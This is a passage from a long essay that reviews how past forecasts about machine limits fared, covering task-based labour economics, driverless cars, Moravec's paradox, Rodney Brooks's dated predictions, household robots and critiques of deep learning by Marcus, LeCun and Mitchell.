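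Susskind's main objection is still correct, and it applies to the requirement premise. The economists had shown that programmers who write rules by hand need people to state the rules first, and they treated this as a requirement of the task. Susskind proposed asking instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do it by some routine, whether or not people use that routine. This is a better question, but it's much harder to answer in advance, because he wrote that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time and his definition doesn't indicate which tasks will be added next. The economists' distinction did give predictions, so people could test it and find that it was wrong.

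### What language models did to the line

By 2022 Autor was much less confident about the future. In May of that year, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022), a review of economists' thinking on the subject with a subtitle that ends in "Vast Uncertainty".

In March 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published an influential estimate of how much work language models could affect. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Some exposed tasks required only the model, and others also required software built around it. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and the model could halve the time for two of them on its own and for four more with added software. The job's exposure is then 20 per cent with the model alone, 60 per cent with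 the software, and 40 per cent on their middle measure, which counts each software task as half.

On the middle measure, about 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were. Translators and writers were among the most exposed, and better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed than badly paid ones. Ten years earlier, Frey and Osborne had found nearly the reverse, that low pay and little education went with high risk.

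Exposure does not mean that a machine replaces anyone. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may simply draft more contracts, which is what the 2003 model predicted for non-routine work. The estimates were also partly guesses, because people and GPT-4 labelled the tasks from short descriptions. Later researchers looked at what people used the models for. In 2025 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft scored occupations using conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot. According to Broady and colleagues, writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service came out as highly susceptible, many of which Frey and Osborne had originally classed as relatively safe. Broady and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anthropic, based on its own usage data, that nearly 75 per cent of computer programming tasks are automatable.

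Tests of finished work address the economists' claim more directly. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI reported 71 per cent for a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable. The tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which real work often doesn't, so the results probably overstate how much of a job a model could do alone.

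Machines also came to do other non-routine tasks from the 2003 table. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a system of language models correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases. Doctors averaged 20 per cent, though they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Frey and Osborne had singled out persuasion as a task that machines would not soon take over. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given a few personal facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner. Frey and Osborne were therefore right about legal writing but wrong about persuasion. The period that The Conversation had called "quite a while" turned out to be about twelve years.

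Broady and colleagues judge that creative intelligence is largely no longer a bottleneck. They cite a 2024 experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as other people's. Ordinary people's jokes are a modest standard, since most are not very funny, but almost nobody expected machines to meet it.

Most of these predictions failed because machines became more general. The same model can write the brief, suggest a diagnosis and answer the question about the dog and the house. Skin cancer is an exception, since a narrow network could already classify images of it in 2017.

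None of this refutes the economists' explanation of the years from 1970 to 1998. That explanation needed only the gap premise, that the computers of the time couldn't do non-routine tasks, which was true. Even the equation may still be useful if economists change which tasks they count as *R* and *N*. But the 2003 list failed as a guide to what computers would be able to do later. This is hardly a fault in the 2003 paper, which used the word "yet" and gave no date.

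The 2013 report is harder to excuse because it gave advice about schooling, and such advice has to stay useful for decades. An American child who started first grade that autumn finished high school in 2025. By then, language models could do much of the writing, explaining and problem-solving that the report had recommended teaching her. Those skills may still help her find and keep a job, which depends on more than whether machines can do the tasks.

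The economists' forecast for manual work has held up better. A language model can suggest why a car's air conditioning blows warm, but somebody still has to open the bonnet and check the wires. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks in some occupations, including dishwashers and short-order cooks. But their measure covered only what language models and software could do, so it could not show whether robots would soon do these jobs.

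## Why did driving and physical work resist machines for so long?

The economists' most famous example of work that computers couldn't do was a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic, which Levy and Murnane (2004) described in *The New Division of Labor*. The driver sees cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and perhaps a policeman, and has to judge where each one is and whether it is a hazard. They wrote that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

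People usually remember Levy and Murnane's claim about driving as stronger than it was. Frey and Osborne, for example, quote it as an assertion that machines can't take over driving in traffic. But in the passage that *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* reproduces, Levy and Murnane called the programming enormously difficult "at present" and made an exception for highly structured situations. They also wrote in their opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do.

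They gave no date, but they wrote the book partly to identify what well-paid work would be left for people "both now and in the future". A reader choosing a career would have expected its examples to last for a few decades.

### From the desert to the city

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, the year the book came out. The course was about 142 miles long. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, led by Stanley, a Volkswagen that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford had converted.

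Neither desert race tested the left turn, because there was no oncoming traffic. DARPA tested it in November 2007 on a closed air force base, with professional drivers in the other cars. To qualify, vehicles had to turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic, and six went on to finish the course.

Thrun then led Google's driverless car project, which the company made public in October 2010. Google's founders had set his team two challenges, according to a New Yorker article retold in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. The cars had to cover 100,000 miles of public road, and then ten difficult routes of a hundred miles each, including the middle of San Francisco. A run didn't count if the person behind the wheel touched the brake. The team took a year and a half to complete the ten routes. But Thrun thought that without somebody ready to take over, the car could go only about 50,000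 miles on freeways before making a major mistake, which he considered far too risky.

Nobody wrote down the full rules for a left turn. A modern driverless car uses lasers and radar to measure the distance and speed of the things around it. This handles much of the judgment of size and position that Levy and Murnane described. Neural networks trained on recorded drives estimate what each car and pedestrian will do next, and the car takes a path that avoids them. The sensors can work better than a person's eyes. One of Google's cars once slowed down on a dark country road before its engineers noticed a deer on the verge. Susskind's objection to the economists, that a machine needn't do a task the way people do it, applies well here.

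Driverless cars still struggled with left turns in 2017, mainly because drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first with small signals that a car can easily misread. John Leonard, who works on driverless cars at MIT, put left turns near the top of his list of challenges, according to Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* (2017). *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) reports that Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, expected safe left turns to take another five to ten years, which was a good forecast.

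Most of the industry was far more optimistic. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, kept a list of 21 forecasts about driverless cars that were current in March 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) counted twelve whose deadlines had passed, and none had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but there were none that year. In December 2020 Uber gave away its driverless car division, along with $400 million to persuade another company to take it.

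Confusing performance with competence, a mistake Brooks (2017) had warned against, probably contributed to this. If a visitor drives us safely across San Francisco, we can assume she could also drive across Boston and would know what to do about a fallen tree. We are used to making this inference about people, but it is often wrong for machines.

### Rare events

In Pittsburgh, courteous drivers let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. In Los Angeles, many drivers roll through stop signs if nothing is coming. Raj Rajkumar, who led Carnegie Mellon's research on driverless cars, spoke of an "endless list of these cases" in which people know from the context when to bend a rule (Claims Journal, *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge*, 2017). The engineers' version of the generality argument is that each odd situation is rare, but there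 are so many kinds that a car keeps encountering new ones.

Suppose there are a million kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. The car would then meet one about every thousand miles. The table shows what happens if the cars learn to handle every kind that any car in the fleet has met, but no others.

| Miles the fleet has driven | Share of the million kinds it has met | Average distance until a car meets a new kind |
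|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 per cent | 1,100 miles |
| 1 billion | 63 per cent | 2,700 miles |
| 5 billion | over 99 per cent | 150,000 miles |

Some odd situations on the road are much more common than others, so a fleet of self-driving cars improves quickly at first and then more slowly. That early progress may have misled the executives of 2017. To handle the rarer situations, a company can wait for its fleet to drive billions of miles, or it can build a car that copes with situations no car has encountered before, which requires generality.

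Brooks doubted that rare events explained all of the delay. He thought some "pretty common aspects of normal driving" in cities and on freeways had been enough to delay the companies before they got to the strange cases.

Companies can also reduce the generality a car needs. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, maps the streets in detail before it carries passengers there, so the car already has the positions of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights and mainly has to deal with whatever is different that day. Waymo also chooses where to operate. Brooks (2026) pointed out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of the ten American cities where Waymo had opened or announced service by then regularly gets much snow. When a car can't interpret a situation, it only needs to detect that, stop, and send pictures to a person who can.

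Brooks watched a case of this outside his house in November 2025. A FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks was afraid it would hit the driver, so he stood in its way. It backed off and tried again, three times in all. After a pause it turned round and drove back up, probably because a remote worker had pointed it in that direction. Brooks thought any human driver would have understood the situation straight away and turned round.

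The companies don't publish how often their cars need this kind of help. Brooks wrote that people believed it was every few miles, which is weak evidence. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm this first, and the staff couldn't answer so many requests quickly, so cars sat waiting and blocked junctions. Power cuts are rare, but one affects every car in the city at the same time, so adding up average rates understates how serious it is.

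### Waymo in late 2026

In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Those robotaxis belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company. One of them had dragged a pedestrian along the road after another car hit her, and General Motors closed the service later in 2024. But Waymo kept operating and opened its San Francisco service to everybody in June 2024. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

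Waymo's cars also crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

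Waymo's own analysis covers about 271 million miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026. There is much less evidence on deaths. Two RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, and Waymo had driven only nearly that far.

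Crash rates are a poor measure of how well a car copes with the unexpected, because a confused car that stops in the middle of a junction usually injures nobody. The situations in which cars get stuck are better evidence. On 4 July 2026 Waymos caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north of San Francisco, where crowds had come to see the fireworks, according to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In November California barred the cars from its freeways after several had driven into a section closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, although it said nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything.

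Most drivers have never seen a row of patrol cars blocking a freeway, but they would understand immediately that they weren't supposed to drive around it. This kind of common sense matters more on a freeway than in town because stopping there to wait for help is dangerous. Waymo has been trying to add some of this ability to its system. In December 2025 it described a component it had built from Google's Gemini language model to handle unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead.

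Computers took three years to make the left turn on DARPA's closed course and sixteen to make it on public streets with nobody at the wheel, counting to October 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Levy and Murnane were right about the computers of 2004 but wrong that somebody had to discover the rules. They were partly right about the abilities involved, because the cars needed much better perception and prediction than any machine had in 2004. But a Waymo can do nothing except drive, so driving on mapped streets turned out to require far less general common sense than most people had thought. The claim that driving requires such common sense still holds for the odd cases that a remote worker has to sort out.

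It has also held up much better for truck drivers, its original subject. Freakonomics Radio mentions that Aurora and Kodiak operate driverless trucks in Texas, but nearly every other truck in the country still had a driver 22 years after the book appeared.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Levy and Murnane gave a similar example. A computer could already play a reasonable game of chess in 1964, but forty years later, they wrote, getting one to cross a crowded room and pick an apple out of a bowl of fruit, as four-year-olds do, was a problem "yet to be solved". In 1964 it had been easy to assume that computers would soon be able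 to do this.

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years evolving to see and move better, and we now do these things so well that we don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seems hard to us because we are bad at it. He also thought that seeing and moving take a great deal of computation. In 1998 he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he put the figure for the whole brain at 100 trillion. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

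The evolutionary explanation fits chess and checkers, but not later progress in vision and mathematics. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old and mathematical research only a few thousand, so machines should have mastered research mathematics long before they could recognise things in photographs. Instead, they learned to recognise things in photographs about a decade earlier. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has also objected that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, because those are interesting. They leave out the many tasks that are easy or hard for both, so a pattern among the remaining examples may not mean much.

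A lack of data explains the order better. The internet is full of text and photographs, and any car with a few sensors can record how people drive. There is no comparable record of what a hand feels when it does up a button. If this is right, the paradox now applies mostly to tasks that involve touch. A self-driving car has to control its steering, power and brakes while avoiding contact with anything around it. A humanoid robot has around 80 joints, and in most useful jobs it has to push, grip or hold something up. Simon's 1960 list of human strengths, which included flexible hands and legs for rough ground, has aged well for the same reason.

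### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a list of predictions with dates that he promised to score every year until 2050. His main reason for them was that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works, which has little to do with what machines can't do. Most of the predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Several of them get a different result when someone else scores them.

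| Prediction | Date | Brooks's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | Not before 2021 (2022 in his 2021 copy) | Right | Right. Cruise began selling night-time rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Undecided. Waymo's service looks like this, but has remote helpers | Failed in 2024, at least as far as passengers are concerned |
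| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right | Right. Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest | Not before 2028 | Right, called early | Not yet due, but very likely right |
| A talking assistant that keeps long-term context | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably right. From April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations |
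| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that gets around almost any home, steps included | Not before 2026 | Right | Right, if four-legged robots don't count |

Brooks's record is good, and much better than that of the executives he was arguing with. But "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right, since they can't be wrong if the event never happens. He also changed what he meant by "driverless" in 2026, when he counted services with remote helpers in scoring his prediction about 50 cities. This didn't affect the result, but if he also counted them for his 2032 prediction, he would have been wrong by eight years.

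He was wrong to think a car would need to drive entirely without people before anyone could run such a service, because a company could start with a car that was nearly good enough and staff to help it.

### Robots in homes and factories

Robots have become better at handling unfamiliar objects and places, though the published tests are mostly from 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Peiqi Liu and colleagues at New York University and Meta tested a robot in ten unfamiliar homes, where it had to pick up objects and put them elsewhere. It succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when the researchers had tidied up first. Later that year another group at the same university reached about 90 per cent in new places on five simple tasks, such as opening a drawer. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training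 data, although it often made mistakes.

Chores take many actions, so small error rates add up. If clearing a table takes twenty actions and a robot gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per action, this rises to 82 per cent. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better, but some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. In a contest in late 2025, teams had to get a simulated robot through fifty household chores, and the winners scored 26 per cent, with credit for partly finished work.

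Brooks was scathing about humanoid robots at the start of 2026. He wrote that the companies' plans for customers' homes all involved a person controlling the robot remotely, and that the robots couldn't get up after a fall. Some of the companies' leaders admitted to the Wall Street Journal that people were expecting too much. That summer, Brooks still knew of no demonstration in a really messy home. The "homes" in the videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in them. He also knew of no robot that could reliably help a frail person with even one thing they need, such as getting out of bed. Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has some commercial interest in this conclusion, but he has also worked on humanoids since 1992.

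Robots have done better in factories and warehouses, where the jobs demand less of them. For much of 2025, humanoids from the company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a repetitive job of the sort narrow robots have done for decades. Robots with suction cups have become very good at picking assorted goods out of a jumbled pile, and Brooks considers them much better at it than any robot hand. The requirement premise was again wrong for part of the work, since a robot doesn't need fingers to pick up a shampoo bottle if it only has to drop it into a box.

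Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data, and that their training methods ignore the forces and inertia that matter when a robot touches something. He may well be right about the current methods. But Bar-Hillel was at least as confident in 1962 that learning machines would never translate, and he also had good reasons to doubt the ones he knew about.

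The claim that machines lack the flexibility to work in ordinary homes has held since the 1950s. They have done better at simple fetching, such as bringing someone an apple. In 2022 researchers at Google connected a language model to a wheeled robot with one arm and gave it 101 requests in a mock kitchen, many of which involved fetching food or drink. It carried out 74 per cent of them, though the room wasn't crowded and the robot was slower than most four-year-olds would have been.

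## What did critics of deep learning say it would not do, and what happened?

By 2016, officials who wanted to reassure people about machines were distinguishing narrow AI, which handles one application such as chess or translation, from general AI, which would match people at every kind of mental task. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House released that October, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two. The council thought it very unlikely that machines would show broad, human-like intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. That December, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) called this only "unlikely".

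The council argued in a footnote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so extending one into a general system was not feasible. It concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, although it also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not they were justified.

A month earlier, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence had published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by seventeen experts, including Rodney Brooks. They found no "general purpose" AI anywhere and wrote that each application takes years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". They expected many more such applications by 2030. They also predicted, too optimistically, that self-driving cars would soon be commonplace.

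The Stanford panel and the council both described the machines of 2016 correctly. But in June 2018 OpenAI trained a network to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, then adapted it with small changes to twelve language tasks, and it set new records on nine of them. Predicting the next word looked like a narrow task, but training on it prepared the network for many others. The Stanford panel's forecast of separately built applications failed well before 2030, because machines became more general. The council's reason for its forecast also failed within a few years. The forecast itself is not yet due and could still come true on a strict reading, since the council defined general AI as covering the full range of mental tasks.

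### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made a much more detailed case in *Deep Learning* (2018), which listed ten limits of the method and attached the words "thus far" to nine of them. Networks needed enormous numbers of examples and were easy to fool. One network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

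Marcus traced many of these failures to a weakness he had found in 1997. He had trained small networks to return whatever number he put in, using only even numbers written in binary. When he then put in 15 (1111), he got 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the network had learned to always produce 0 as the last digit. A person would have guessed that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus concluded that networks do well on cases that lie among their training examples and badly on cases outside them. He thought they lacked a way to apply a rule to a variable, as an ordinary computer program does, and he wanted researchers to combine them with symbolic AI.

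He expected the same weakness in everyday reasoning, such as working out whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, or how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. No training set covers such questions, and he wrote that they "essentially lie outside the scope" of what deep learning is good for.

Marcus set no deadline, but he did consider the method that later worked. Some leading researchers wanted to train networks on unlabelled material, for instance by having them predict the next frame of a film. He thought this was useful but did not think it brought networks closer to open-ended inference. Developers train large language models in much the same way, by having them predict the next word, and by the end of 2022 these models could answer the carrot question and give sensible advice about the bicycle.

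Another of Marcus's examples went out of date even sooner. He wrote that a person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 knows at once whether they have one, but that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from such a definition. In May 2020 OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it produced a sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles" during a game of tag.

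Marcus also suggested four challenges to push the field beyond what it could do with large sets of labelled examples. One was eighth-grade science. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. It combined several methods, some of them symbolic, but most of its recent improvement came from language models. Another of Marcus's tasks, building a robot that could put up a tent or IKEA shelves from the instructions, has remained a challenge for much longer.

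### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, reporting his tests of OpenAI's 2019 language model. He typed the start of a passage and let GPT-2 continue it. When the passage described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. Another passage described a man from Delphi, which it placed in Greece, and left GPT-2 to fill in the language he most likely spoke. GPT-2 answered Greek on the first attempt, Latin on the second and "Coptic Arabic" on the third.

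Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. A reader who follows a story about trophies keeps track of them, and he thought GPT-2 could not do this. He saw the model as a huge test of John Locke's idea that a mind can get nearly everything from experience, because it had learned from 40 gigabytes of text with almost no built-in knowledge. He judged that the experiment had so far failed.

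GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, came out four months later. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had a colleague with access run 157 tests on it that August. In one test, the prompt described you pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, sniffing it, and drinking it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." They wrote in the title of their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

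*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals essentially meaningless because of how the questions were chosen. Marcus and Davis had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones the game answered correctly without keeping a record. The tests therefore showed that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes about everyday life, but not how often it made them.

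In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle. A critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial questions that a new model gets wrong and argues that answering them takes real intelligence. Somebody builds a bigger model of the same kind that answers them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial questions. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander doubted that people have a neat inner model of the world either. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who also struggled with some of them.

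That comparison is fairly weak, since a five-year-old who miscounts cookies still knows a lot about them. The cycle is stronger evidence. By December 2026 the leading models could easily handle the tasks involving trophies, plates and grape juice, which had not required the separate machinery for tracking objects that Marcus thought was missing.

### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had helped to invent deep learning. He objected to training models only on text, though he didn't share Marcus's enthusiasm for symbols. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example that if you put an object on a table and push the table, everybody knows the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

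LeCun's prediction was unusually clear. It specified a task and said that models trained on text alone would never be able to do it. It failed within about a year, when models of the ChatGPT generation gave the right answer. LeCun may well have been right that nobody had written down this exact fact. But people often write about cups on trays, luggage on carts and plates sliding off tables on ships, and a network can learn the fact from these, much as it learns the relative sizes of boxes and pens.

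He also argued that small error rates add up, as they do for a robot clearing a table. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and a wrong turn is permanent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argued that language models that generate text one token at a time become less reliable as their answers get longer, because each token could make the answer wrong. If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 90 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. In 2023 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using models of this type.

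The formula is correct, but it wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. From late 2024, developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and these often include a check that catches an earlier mistake, followed by a second attempt. Such models usually give better answers when they generate more tokens. LeCun's prediction about what people will use has a 2028 deadline, but it looks very likely to fail. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that trains models of the physical world by a different method. If robots that use this method overtake those that depend on language models, his diagnosis will look much stronger than the example he gave for it.

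### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed four fallacies for people's repeated over-optimism about AI. She gave no deadlines, so her argument can be judged by how well each fallacy separated good forecasts from bad ones over the next five years.

One fallacy is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart had compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell named three systems that people had greeted as first steps: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. She was right about Deep Blue and Watson, but GPT-3 was a step, because OpenAI made ChatGPT from an improved version of it. The fallacy is real, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone tell which narrow successes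 will lead to more general systems.

People also assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Mitchell's examples of the hardest things for machines included walking down a crowded pavement, which is still hard for robots, and carrying on a conversation, which ChatGPT could do the following year. She borrowed another example, charades, from Marcus and called the abilities it takes "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". Models were still much worse than people at understanding mime in early 2025, when Hengzhi Li and colleagues asked them questions about videos of mime artists. The models generally got between 20 and 30 per cent right, and people got 86 per cent.

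The third fallacy she describes is naming programs and tests after human abilities. Programs had already beaten people on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in the title, partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, and newspapers reported that computers could now read better than people. Her warning is good advice about how to interpret a score, and it will not go out of date.

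The last belief Mitchell criticized is that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. One of her examples was a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, that understanding documents as people do would probably take trillions of connections, when the biggest networks had billions. He was sure that better hardware would close the gap. Hardware did improve, and networks with around a trillion adjustable numbers now handle documents very well. This doesn't settle whether intelligence needs a body, because the models learned from text written by people who have bodies.

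Mitchell thought machines lacked the basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other minds that infants have, as well as the ability to form abstractions and analogies. She wrote that "no one yet knows" how to give machines either. Her account of what machines lacked was fair in 2021. She left open whether bigger networks and more data would be enough.

### Five tasks for 2029 and ten for 2027

Marcus eventually did what few critics do and put dates on his claims. In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if there was no artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus offered him a bet, and other people added to the stake until it reached half a million dollars, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced in Fortune. Marcus named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

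- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk would have won if machines managed three of them. He didn't take the bet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a similar bet with Marcus in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* drops the cooking task, keeps the other four and adds six. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, at a reasonable cost and without a completely separate system for each. A panel of judges will decide, so the positions below are estimates.

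| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Probably within reach for the plot, less certain for the jokes |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Very probably within reach |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with nothing invented | Close, but invented details still turn up |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Good results on small unfamiliar games, such as those in François Chollet's latest ARC test; less clear for big commercial ones |
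| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Within reach if the model looks up every case |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | The length is easy, but "bug-free" is hard to establish |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No sign of it |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No sign of it |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Arguable. The best candidates are in mathematics, which has no Nobel prize |
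| Turn written proofs into checked code | Done for two of the hardest proofs there are |

Performance changed quickly on some of the tasks that critics said deep learning would not do, such as reading novels. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models whole novels, most of them recent, along with pairs of statements, one true and one false. The best model judged both statements correctly for 56 per cent of the pairs, and human readers did so for 97 per cent. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that sixteen of its agents had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the core of the Linux operating system. The compiler still had faults, and an expert had designed the tests that guided the agents.

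Marcus could easily win this bet even though machines can now do most of the tasks on the list. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI has to pass all eight of the other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, against $2,000 from Marcus, so on the money alone he needed about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. The same forecasters put the chance that AI would be able to read novels before 2030 at 99 per cent. The challenge to Musk was much easier for AI to meet. AI would probably pass the film, novel and proof tasks today, so Marcus would lose.

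Marcus has also been right in disputing bolder predictions. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* how the stake offered against Musk's prediction rose to ten million dollars. Musk's date passed without any such machine.

### Turning proofs into checked code

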